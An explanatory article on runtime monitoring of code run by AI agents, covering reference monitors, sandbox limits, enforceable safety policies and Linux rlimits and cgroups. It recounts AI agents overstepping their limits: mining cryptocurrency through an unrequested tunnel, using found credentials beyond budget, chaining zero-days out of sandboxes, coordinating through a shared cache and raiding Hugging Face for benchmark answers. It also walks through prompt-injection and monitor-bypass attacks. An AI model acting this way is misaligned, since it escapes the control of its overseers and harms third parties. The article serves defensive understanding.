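# Runtime monitoring of code executed by AI agents: resource limits, timeouts and behavioural tracing

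## Generated code, the machine it runs on and the monitor that watches it

Runtime monitoring means observing a program while it runs and intervening when it breaks a rule. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI agents have given it a new and difficult kind of program to monitor. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next action. Many of these actions are shell commands or short programs that the model wrote seconds earlier and that no person reads before they run.

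A monitor here is a mechanism outside the generated code that observes its execution and may intervene. It might cap a program's memory use, stop the program after ten minutes, or refuse to let it delete a file. Monitors are used alongside static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what running code can reach. Monitoring adds a record of what the code did and, in better designs, a chance to stop an action before it takes effect.

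### The path of a tool call

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a Python project. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, a shell) and gives its argument (here, instructions to install the project's dependencies and then run its tests). So far the model has only produced text. The harness parses that text, starts a process inside the sandbox and returns the result to the model. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for both commercial and open-source coding agents.

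A process is a running program with its own memory. In the example, the shell is one process. It starts the package installer, which may start a compiler, and then the test runner, which may start a dozen more processes. A process tree is a process together with every process it started, directly or indirectly. A short command can produce a very large tree, and some of its processes can keep running after the shell has exited and the harness has passed the shell's output to the model.

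None of these processes can reach the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files, processes and connections, and a program must request access to them through system calls. To make a system call, the program places a number for the operation, along with its arguments, where the kernel will read them, and then executes a special instruction that switches the processor into a privileged mode. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, does the work or returns an error, and hands control back. Opening or deleting a file, making a network connection, starting a process and obtaining more memory all require system calls. Computation alone does not, so a program stuck in an endless loop can use processor time indefinitely without making one. This is one reason agents need time limits as well as tracing.

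The sandbox around the process tree is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that share a kernel with the rest of the machine, but the kernel restricts their view of files, other processes and the network. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel.

When the command finishes, the harness appends the programs' printed output to the conversation. The model learns about the run from this output, which can be a poor account of what happened. Running tests took the largest share of shell time in the 144 software tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, at 73% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM-4.7-Flash. A test run executes the project's own code and every library it loads. Much of the code that runs on an agent's behalf is therefore code the model didn't write and may never have read.

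### Where the trouble comes from

Some of the harm comes from ordinary error. In September 2026, an agent was rebuilding a test environment on a Windows machine when it encountered junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The project's version history was also lost. No attack was involved, and deleting files was a normal part of the task.

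Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. The coding tool Cline used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026) explains that the bot could run shell commands, started whenever any user opened a report, and had the report's title in its prompt. An attacker put instructions in a title, the bot carried them out, and the attacker obtained the credential for publishing Cline's releases. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of a compromised version over eight hours.

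A malicious package can cause harm even when the model behaves well. On November 17, 2026, two hijacked releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python libraries. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that they ran a credential stealer every time Python started. The releases stayed up for roughly 45 minutes, and the package has about 190,000 downloads a month. An agent that installed it during those 45 minutes would have run the same command as on any other day.

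The remaining source is the model itself, when it pursues something its user did not ask for. The clearest account comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a coding model named ROME. The team was alerted by Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than by its training curves, when the firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The team first took this for a break-in or a misconfiguration. When the violations recurred, it matched the firewall's timestamps against its own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address and used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no task prompt had mentioned either.

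These causes need different fixes, but a mistaken deletion and a malicious one reach the kernel as the same system call. A monitor can therefore block a harmful act without knowing who or what caused it. Its main difficulty is that a legitimate deletion uses the same call.

### Observe, decide, act

A monitor observes events and records them in order as a trace. It compares the trace with a policy, a set of rules that defines which events or sequences of events are allowed. Depending on the result, it lets the operation go ahead, refuses it, kills the process, or alerts a person.

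Software does not have to do all three. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI agents carry out machine-learning research, a separate monitoring agent followed each run and reported anything unusual, and the human researchers decided how to respond. The monitor read the research agent's transcript together with its activity and spending on every service. In one run, it reported that the research agent, Claude Opus 5, had found credentials in its container and was using them to query other models outside its budget. The researchers stopped the run after the agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. Human review was fast enough in this case, but it would probably have been too slow to stop 48,000 deletions in under two minutes.

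An automated monitor can still act too late to prevent harm. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) staged an attack with a tool named validate_patch, which checks that a code change is well formed, as it claims to, but also silently deletes a system file that holds the passwords of user groups. AgentSentinel, an existing defence that watches events as they occur and kills the offending process, flagged the deletion, but the file was already gone. Joos and Pradel's own system, AgentBouncer, holds each system call before the kernel executes it. It denied the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

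An agent has to be told when the monitor refuses an action. AgentBouncer makes a blocked call fail with an ordinary permission error, which many programs already handle, and adds a note about the denial to the tool's output. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can also hold an effect in a staging area and decide later whether to release it. Notifying the agent matters even more in that case, because an agent that isn't told about a refusal will continue as if the effect had taken place.

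### The reference monitor

Security engineers judge such mechanisms by a standard that dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel saw that the hard case was a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run any program. Controlling who can get onto the machine does not stop such a user. Generated code is in much the same position because it runs with the agent's permissions, on a machine the agent is allowed to use.

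Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that every reference by a program to any other program, data or device must pass a check against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program; each column is an object, such as a file or a device; and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. The hardware and software that enforce the table have to meet three demands:

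- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If the programs it governs can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security machinery, and they too have to be tamper-proof and small enough to test completely.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

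Later accounts often split "always invoked" into two requirements. No route may bypass the mechanism, and the mechanism must run at every access on the routes that go through it.

Anderson tested a commercial system, a Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism didn't solve the problem. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

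*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applied Anderson's criteria to agent defences and concluded that only those outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. The model may not follow a rule written into its prompt. A defence outside the model can still fail, though. The same paper examined three command-line agents that checked file paths in one tool but not in the next, so a write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell.

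Claims of complete coverage therefore deserve some suspicion. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents an experimental operating system for agents, and its first version claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through a check. A later recount found 59 paths, 43 of them checked, and the author withdrew the claim. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all the classical properties for ARM, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools, provided that no other path to the tools exists. The claim is reasonable under that condition, but ARM checks only tool calls. Once it has approved a call that runs a script, it does not check the script's access to files.

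### What the monitor itself depends on

Every monitor depends on components that it cannot check. The trusted computing base is the set of hardware and software whose failure would defeat the security of the whole system. "Trusted" here means depended on, not necessarily trustworthy. A monitor that intercepts system calls depends on the kernel that delivers them, so a flaw in a kernel that a container shares with its host can defeat both the container and the monitor. Anderson acknowledged that the concept also assumes that the hardware works, that the system has correctly identified its users, and that somebody has secured the building and the communication lines.

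Joos and Pradel give the equivalent list for a coding agent. They trust the user to submit a legitimate task, the harness to be unmodified, and the kernel, the installed system tools and the company that serves the model to behave properly. They assume that the model makes mistakes and that attackers can manipulate it, but not that it is malicious. They do not trust add-on tools from unverified sources, scripts already on the machine, or the repository under repair and its dependencies.

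*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary programs reach files and networks through one well-defined interface, the system call, while agents have no comparable interface for their tools. A malicious add-on can change what an agent's commands do by replacing a helper script or registering its own version of a familiar tool. A monitor that recognises tools by name can miss the substitution. One that checks the resulting system calls is less exposed, though it still needs a policy that does not automatically allow everything a "trusted" program does.

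AgentBouncer also includes a language model in its trusted base. Fixed rules handle the common cases and the model decides the others, which is why the company serving that model appears on the list. The model adds flexibility that fixed rules lack, but it fits poorly with Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to test completely. In the system's evaluation, the share of successful attacks fell from 99.41% to 10.59%, which works out to 36 of 340 attacks still succeeding. This reduction is very useful, but it was measured on one set of attacks and does not provide the guarantee Anderson asked for.

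### What code does and what the model says

An agent's run leaves a transcript and a trace. The transcript contains the prompt, the model's stated reasoning, its tool calls and the text they returned. The trace contains the events that followed on the machine. Researchers build monitors for both, and people often call either kind just a "monitor". Transcript monitors look for signs of manipulation, deception or bad intent in what the model writes. This section covers trace monitors, which examine what code does as it runs.

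The validate_patch attack shows how far the records can diverge. Its transcript contained only a sensible tool call and a correct validation result. Two defences that read only the transcript, LlamaGuard-Prompt and Drift, allowed the call, and the file disappeared. A third, LlamaGuard-Tool, kept the file safe only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the boundary at which a control operates determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

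A trace doesn't show the purpose of a system call, such as whether a user whose directory is being deleted wanted a clean build or is about to lose a month's work. AgentBouncer therefore gives its arbiter the task description, the tool call and the model's stated reason for making it, along with the system call being judged. AgentBouncer is still a monitor of code, because it permits or refuses operations on the machine, but it also uses context from the transcript, some of which a manipulated model may have written.

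## What static checks and sandboxes miss, and what a monitor can enforce

Code run by agents needs monitoring because no check before execution reliably identifies harmful programs. The reasons are partly mathematical and partly to do with how agents' commands work.

### Why no checker can settle every program

The simplest question about a program is whether it ever stops. Suppose a checker H takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. Another program, D, can then take the text of a program p and use H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that p halts, and stops if H reports that p runs forever.

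When D runs on its own text, it loops if H reports that it will halt, and halts if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Alan Turing published the original version of this result in 1936.

The same argument works for questions other than halting. Wrap a program p in a new program that first runs p inside a simulated machine, where it can't touch real files, and then deletes a particular folder. The new program deletes the folder exactly when p halts. A checker that could always determine whether a program deletes that folder would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program. The theorem covers only what programs do, so a checker can still decide properties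 of their text, such as whether a script has fewer than 100 lines.

These results rule out a checker that always finishes and is right about all programs, but not one that handles most of the programs people write. They also don't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A checker could in principle follow an isolated machine until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

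*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses computability theory to define which policies static analysis can enforce. The policy must be decidable, meaning that some algorithm can accept or reject every program in finite time. Running a program for a fixed trial period also counts as static analysis, provided that the trial always ends in a yes or a no. One of the paper's examples is a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector of a disk, modelled as cells 0 to 511. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether it will comply. A monitor can enforce the policy without predicting what the program will do, because it can check each write as the program attempts it and refuse any addressed to those cells.

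### What a command's text leaves out

Agents' commands are also hard to check before they run because a shell assembles them as it goes, filling in variables, expanding file names and inserting the output of one command into another. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether* that a single line that runs a Python script, or a pipeline with variables in it, can perform file and network operations that are difficult to predict.

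A list of "safe" commands can miss what a command will do when it runs. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which let certain commands run without human approval, including `cat`, which prints the contents of a file. The list didn't account for shell commands that contain other commands, and a prompt injection in a project's README file exploited this to download and run code. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. Willison distrusts all such lists and prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process has permission to do. Nvidia similarly notes in its guidance that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, because they have to run what they write to see whether it works. Nvidia also warns against approving a command once and letting it run many times afterwards. The script that the command starts may change between runs, even if the command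 stays the same.

Some code reaches the machine only after the check has run. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an attack through Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. A developer or an automated build installed a poisoned version, usually as a dependency several levels below the requested package. A script attached to the poisoned version ran during installation and searched for credentials using an AI command-line tool that the developer had already authorised. The script first checked the operating system and exited on Windows, so a trial run there would have shown nothing wrong.

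A familiar name can refer to different code at different times. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, rather than a person, approves commands. Willison describes an attack on it by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which the agent unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that imported a standard Python library. Python loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of one of its own. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to kill the malicious process, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

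Data can also make running time hard to predict. A script might download a list of customers page by page, following each page's link to the next until there are no more links. The code is correct and the loop is ordinary, but if a server fault makes page 40 link to itself, the script never finishes, and reading the script would not have revealed this.

### What static analysis does better

A static analyser can cover every path through a program, including a branch that executes only on the last day of the month, and can do so before any harm occurs, whereas a monitor observes one run at a time. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider notes that a program proved to obey a policy needs no runtime enforcement. He describes one scheme, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with such a proof and the receiving machine checks it automatically before running the program.

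No checker can always be right and always finish, so its designer has to give something up. A clear example is eBPF, the Linux kernel's facility for running small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. An endless loop there could hang the whole machine, so a component called the verifier examines every eBPF program as it loads and accepts only programs that will terminate. Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* that the verifier rejects unbounded loops, accesses outside permitted memory, reads from registers that hold no value yet, and programs whose instructions are too complex to analyse.

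This guarantee means that the verifier rejects many harmless programs. For example, a loop that walks along a finite list will always stop, but the verifier rejects it unless it can establish a maximum number of steps. Because of these restrictions, Galletta had to make the policy language of his monitoring system, BPFence, less expressive than it could have been.

This trade-off is reasonable for a monitor, which is small and runs with the kernel's full privileges, but a verifier this strict would reject much of the code an agent ordinarily runs. Package installers, test suites and web servers contain many loops whose length depends on the files and requests they receive, and a web server is meant to run indefinitely.

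### What a sandbox permits

A sandbox limits what code can reach, without trying to predict what the code will do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause, and argues that the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. A sandbox caps that damage. But an agent needs resources such as files, processor time, network access and credentials to do much work, and it can misuse any it receives without breaking out of the sandbox.

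Computation is the easiest resource to overlook. In the ROME incident, the firewall alerts also covered attempts to probe or access resources on the internal network, and *Let It Flow* describes the agent's behaviour as outside the intended sandbox, so at least one boundary had failed. But the cryptocurrency mining ran on graphics processors that the team had already allocated to the job. Using them for another purpose did not cross a sandbox boundary, and the firewall could detect it only because mining also produces network traffic. A program that wasted the same processors without using the network would not have triggered a firewall alert. A monitor of processor use might have caught it, although heavy use of graphics processors is expected during training.

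A sandbox can't distinguish a program that holds a valid password for a service from any other program that talks to the service. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent whose authority specified which address it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Sandboxing determined whether the agent could reach the booking system, but not what it could do there.

One partial remedy is to keep the credential outside the sandbox. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison reviewed, sandboxed code holds only a placeholder, and an outside proxy replaces it with the real key when a request goes to an approved host. Malicious code can't steal a key it never receives, but it can still misuse the key by sending requests to approved hosts through the proxy.

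Permitted connections can also carry data out. *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent* covers an attack disclosed by the security company Lasso, in which text from outside could trick the agent into sending secrets over a connection its sandbox left open. Nvidia placed the scenarios outside its bug bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured. That was correct on the conventional definition, under which a sandbox succeeds if the program inside can't break out into the host, but the attack would still expose the secrets.

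Finally, a sandbox may permit more than its operators think. Willison summarises a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs. The prompts had told Claude that its environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Claude compromised the systems of real organisations as if they were part of the exercise, and didn't need to escape the sandbox to do so. A record of outgoing connections would have shown the mistake during the runs if a person or program had been checking it.

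### Whether stronger walls would be enough

The walls themselves can also fail. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test from the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly got out of a standard virtual machine. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent, to which even a simulated display adds. This suggests a fairly simple response: expose less, fix the flaws and build better sandboxes. How far that response can go is the question behind an essay by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

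Green's main case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. From about April 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems probed for a way onto the open internet. Their only permitted route out was a proxy that fetched software packages. By late May they had found a chain of zero-days (flaws with no fix yet) in the proxy. They also used it as a message board to divide up work. They eventually broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security benchmark. By July 19, agents had administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster and were reading its cloud secrets.

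Much of this supports better isolation. The software engineer Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought that an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. On this view, the incident shows that one company isolated its agents badly. Green's account gives this view some support, since it describes how OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine after an earlier alarm without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

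In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes could use a shared package cache as a message board, leaving instructions that changed what other agents did. Even perfect sandboxes would not have prevented this, because every agent had to read from the cache to do its job. Green argues that personal agents could pass instructions through email or shared documents in the same way, which would make possible a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. This is a forecast. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but Green notes that none has yet been found in the wild.

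The technology chief of Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, told Reuters that the rogue agent had run code in a customer's sandboxes through an address that the customer had published and anyone could use. Modal's isolation was intact, according to the statement that Willison quotes.

So the evidence favours Green's doubts, but it gives little reason to rely on monitoring instead. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May but did not act until early July, when the traffic crashed the proxy. A monitor can deal with actions that a sandbox allows, but it also depends on the sandbox's isolation, because an agent with administrator rights on a machine may be able to switch off that machine's monitor.

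### Policies that a halting monitor can enforce

Monitoring also has theoretical limits, which differ from those of static analysis. Schneider considered mechanisms that observe the steps of a program and terminate it if it is about to violate a policy. Their decisions can depend only on what has happened so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done under other circumstances. Anderson's reference monitor belongs to this class, as do firewalls and most of the protection in an operating system.

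Write a run as a sequence of steps, finite or infinite. Schneider showed that a policy must meet three conditions before such a mechanism can enforce it:

- The policy must judge each run on its own. A program satisfies the policy exactly when every one of its possible runs passes the same test.
- If a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too. The program might stop at any moment, so a monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will put it right.
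- If a run fails the test, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor never reaches a point at which it has grounds to act.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties. Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Examples include "never write to the boot sector" and any rule that forbids particular users or programs from particular operations on particular files.

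Schneider also gave a way to write these policies down, which he called a security automaton. It consists of a set of states and a set of permitted moves between them. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it looks for a move that matches the step. If there is one, the program continues and the automaton changes state accordingly. If there isn't, the monitor halts the program. His own example forbids sending messages after reading a file. For an agent, the useful version forbids sending after reading a secret:

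A monitor can stop a program from sending data after it reads a secret by tracking whether the read has happened. The program starts in the "not read" state, where every step is allowed, including a send. Reading the secret moves it to the "read" state, where the monitor allows any step except a send.

"send" has no move from READ,

so the monitor halts the program
```

Suppose an agent uploads a test report, opens a file of passwords, runs more tests, and then uploads the report again. The monitor starts in NOT READ and permits the first upload. Opening the password file moves the monitor to READ, where it remains while the tests run. It then halts the program at the second upload, although the command is identical to the first. A filter that checks each system call separately would have to allow both uploads or refuse both. As Galletta points out, seccomp, the standard Linux filter for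 system calls, has this limitation because it can't track which files a process has opened.

Two states are enough here, and Schneider expected most real policies to need only modest memory. Defining "send" is the difficult part. A program may have many ways to get a message out, some of them obscure, and the automaton enforces the intended policy only if its definition of "send" covers all of them. "Read the secret" is also hard to define, particularly once the secret has passed through other files.

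If several monitors run together, the program must satisfy all their policies, so a complicated safety policy can be split into simple ones. A monitor may also enforce a stricter policy than intended, since forbidding more runs can't break a safety property. Even a monitor that forbids every run enforces every safety policy, so a count of blocked attacks means little without a count of the harmless work the monitor also blocked.

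### From "eventually" to "within T seconds"

"Every program that the agent starts must eventually halt" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happen, rather than a safety property. A program might still halt no matter how long it has been running, so no finite stretch of execution proves a violation, and a monitor never has grounds to intervene.

Adding a deadline turns halting into a safety property, because "the program must halt within T seconds" is violated at a definite moment, when T seconds have passed and the program is still running. A monitor can enforce this property by killing the program at the deadline, since the kill itself makes the program halt on time.

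The halting problem has no general solution, so the monitor enforces a stricter requirement that it can check, which is that a program finish within a time limit T. When it kills a program at ten minutes, nobody learns whether the program was stuck or would have finished at eleven. Some useful work is lost as a result, and the amount depends on T.

Adding a deadline doesn't make every liveness requirement enforceable. "The service must answer each user within ten seconds" also fails at a definite moment, but halting the service at that moment doesn't produce an answer. Schneider made the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, but no monitor of this type can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can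 enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if it is a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Galletta builds this distinction into BPFence. Some points in the Linux kernel let a monitor refuse an operation before it completes, while others report it only afterwards. If a policy requires blocking an event that can only be reported afterwards, BPFence's compiler rejects the policy. A tool without this check could accept the policy and leave its operator believing that the kernel was enforcing it.

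BPFence can also express rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within a set time". Its formal semantics gives such a rule the verdict "ok" while nothing is outstanding, "pending" once A has occurred but B has not, and "violated" if the deadline passes without B. Without a deadline, a rule that B must eventually follow could stay pending forever.

### Monitors that edit, and programs that someone rewrites

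*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than kill a program. An edit automaton can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own.

Besides letting the program continue, edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose a policy requires every deleted customer record to have an entry in an audit log, but lets the program perform the two operations in either order. A halting monitor can't enforce this policy exactly. If the program deletes first, the partial run already violates the policy, though the log entry may still follow. An edit automaton can suppress the deletion, wait for the log entry, and then insert the deletion. If the entry never comes, the record is not deleted. The database and the log therefore comply with the policy at every moment, even though the policy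 fails Schneider's second condition.

Holding actions back has practical drawbacks. If the program counts the remaining records while the monitor is holding back the deletion, the monitor must either return results consistent with a completed deletion or report that the deletion is still pending. Some actions also can't be delayed. A program that needs the reply to a request before its next step will get stuck if the monitor withholds the request.

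Another approach is to change the program before it runs so that it can't violate the policy. In software-based fault isolation, a tool inserts instructions before memory operations to check or adjust their addresses. Schneider and a colleague extended the idea by building security automata into programs for Intel processors and the Java virtual machine. The monitor is then part of the program, and the tool can leave out checks that it can show are unnecessary. The surrounding code must not be able to skip or alter the checks, and everyone has to trust the tool that inserted them. Using this approach with an agent is harder because the tool must process all the code before it runs, including whatever a package installer downloads partway through the task.

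Hamlen and colleagues compared rewriting with static analysis and monitoring in a single mathematical model. They found that the formal version of Schneider's class includes policies that no rewriter can enforce, even though a rewriter can insert a monitor into a program. Closer analysis showed that no execution monitor can enforce those policies either, so the class is an upper limit on what monitors can enforce, not an exact description. The policies monitors can enforce are those in the class that a rewriter can also enforce.

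Their model also separates two easily confused reasons a monitor can fail. It may lack the computing power to reach a verdict from the information it has, in which case a better mechanism might succeed. Or the relevant event may never reach it, and then no mechanism that relies on the same events can help. For example, an agent's monitor might not see a database write that another process performs on the agent's behalf.

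### Leaks that no single run reveals

Some policies fail Schneider's first condition because judging them means comparing different runs. The most important is non-interference, which requires public outputs to stay the same when only the secret inputs change.

A monitor of system calls can record identical traces for two programs even when only one of them leaks a secret. For example, two programs might each read a password and then send a one-word message to a server. The first always sends "yes". The second sends "yes" if the password begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise. If the password begins with "c", both send "yes", but only the second program's message reveals anything about the password, namely which half of the alphabet its first letter comes from. The traces don't show this difference because it depends on what the second program would have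 sent if the password had been different.

Halting a program can even create a leak. Schneider observes that a set of runs may satisfy an information-flow policy while a subset of those runs does not. If a monitor halts a program only when the password begins with "c", anyone who notices the halt learns the first letter.

Monitors get around this by enforcing a stricter rule. The automaton above forbids every message after the secret has been read, so it stops both the program that leaks and the one that always sends "yes". Sistla and colleagues make a similar compromise in Tether. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them, even when the written bytes are unrelated to the file that was read. Such rules can block many real leaks, but they also stop some programs that have leaked nothing.

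## Limits on memory, processor time, processes and disk

A resource limit is among the simplest safety properties to enforce. Whatever the program is for, the kernel keeps a running count, such as the bytes of memory in use, and acts when the count reaches a fixed number. Linux has an older set of limits that mostly apply to single processes and a newer set that applies to whole process trees. The newer set suits agents better because one tool call can start dozens of processes.

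### Limits on a single process

A program sets the older limits, known as rlimits, with the system call `setrlimit`, and a shell user sets them with the command `ulimit`. Each has a soft limit, which the kernel enforces, and a hard limit, which is the ceiling for the soft one. An ordinary process can raise its soft limit up to the hard limit. It can lower the hard limit but can't raise it again. A harness therefore has to set the hard limit before it starts generated code, because the code could raise a soft limit itself.

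The Linux man-pages project's *getrlimit* (2025) gives the details of each limit. These matter most for generated code:

| Limit | What the kernel counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLIMIT_AS | Address space of one process | A request for more memory fails with an error |
| RLIMIT_CPU | Processor time of one process, in seconds | A signal each second from the soft limit on, then a kill at the hard limit |
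| RLIMIT_FSIZE | Size of any one file the process writes | A signal that ends the process, unless the program handles it |
| RLIMIT_NOFILE | Open files and connections of one process | The next attempt to open one fails |
| RLIMIT_NPROC | Processes and threads of one user | The next attempt to start one fails |

RLIMIT_AS limits address space, which a program can reserve in large amounts without filling it with data, so a tight limit can stop a program that uses little real memory. RLIMIT_RSS was meant to cap real memory, but it has no effect on current kernels. A program can catch the signal sent at the soft limit on processor time and keep running, so only the hard limit guarantees that the program stops.

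Per-process limits don't cap a script's total usage, because each child process inherits its parent's limits but has its usage counted separately. Suppose a harness gives a script an RLIMIT_AS of 2 GB on a machine with 64 GB of memory, and the script starts 40 workers. Each worker may use 2 GB, so together they can demand 80 GB and exhaust the machine's memory without any process exceeding its limit. Processor time has the same problem, because each new worker starts with the full allowance.

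RLIMIT_NPROC counts across processes, but it includes everything the same user is running, even processes unrelated to the agent. The kernel also doesn't enforce it for processes that run as root, the administrator account, which many containers use to run their programs.

### Limits on a process tree

A cgroup, or control group, is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel counts and limits together. The kernel's reference is *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), which its developers keep up to date. Cgroups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. A new process starts in its parent's group, so the package installer, the compiler and the test workers all count towards the same total without extra work by the harness. A group can have stricter limits than its parent group, but it is still bound by the limits of every group above it.

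An administrator sets a limit by writing a value to a file. The group for one tool call might have these settings:

```
memory.high        3G
memory.max         4G
memory.oom.group   1
cpu.max            50000 100000
pids.max           200
```

All the numerical limits here default to "max", meaning no limit, so creating a group restricts nothing by itself.

**Memory.** The memory limit covers the programs' own data, cached file contents, network buffers and some of the kernel's own data. It also covers files on a tmpfs, a file system held in memory. If `/tmp` is a tmpfs, a script that fills it will reach the memory limit rather than a disk limit.

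When the group goes above `memory.high`, the kernel slows its processes and reclaims memory from them by dropping data it can fetch again, such as cached copies of files, or moving other data to swap space on disk. It does not kill any processes at this point, and in extreme cases usage can keep rising. Heo recommends this limit where an outside process watches the group and can grant it more memory or end the job.

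When a group reaches `memory.max`, the kernel again tries to reclaim memory. If that fails, it invokes the out-of-memory (OOM) killer, which kills a process in the group. The kernel counts memory when a program first uses it, not when the program reserves it. A request for 20 GB under a 4 GB limit will therefore usually succeed, but the script will die partway through filling the memory. RLIMIT_AS would have refused the request with an error that the script could handle, which is one reason to set both limits.

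Swap has a separate limit, `memory.swap.max`. Without it, a group that reaches `memory.max` may swap to disk and become very slow instead of being killed.

Killing one process can leave the rest in a bad state. For example, a test runner may wait indefinitely for results from a worker that no longer exists. With `memory.oom.group` set to 1, the kernel kills every process in the group except those an administrator has specially protected. The harness should therefore run in a different group, or it may be killed along with the script and lose the agent's conversation. The kernel's rules favour this layout anyway, since a group that divides memory among subgroups can't hold processes of its own, unless it is the root group. Choosing a value for `memory.max` is harder because agents' memory use comes in short, large spikes, as Zheng and colleagues found.

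**Processor time.** The two numbers in `cpu.max` are a quota and a period, both in microseconds. The setting above allows 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, or half of one processor core. When the group has used its quota, the kernel stops running its processes until the next period begins.

Suppose a program needs 10 seconds of processor time:

- 10 seconds ÷ 50 milliseconds per period = 200 periods
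- 200 periods × 100 milliseconds = 20 seconds of real time

The program takes at least about 20 seconds. The exact minimum is slightly lower because the program can finish without waiting out the last period. Splitting the work among four threads doesn't help, since they share the same quota. They use it up in 12.5 milliseconds and then wait for the remaining 87.5. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control*, a group can briefly exceed its quota by about a millisecond per processor, using time left over from earlier periods, but its average stays within the quota.

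A `cpu.max` quota limits how fast a program uses processor time but never ends the program. An endless loop will run forever at reduced speed, so a time limit is still necessary and must allow for the slowdown. Cgroups also have no cap on total processor time, but the kernel records the total in `cpu.stat`, so a supervising program can read that file and stop the group when the total gets too high.

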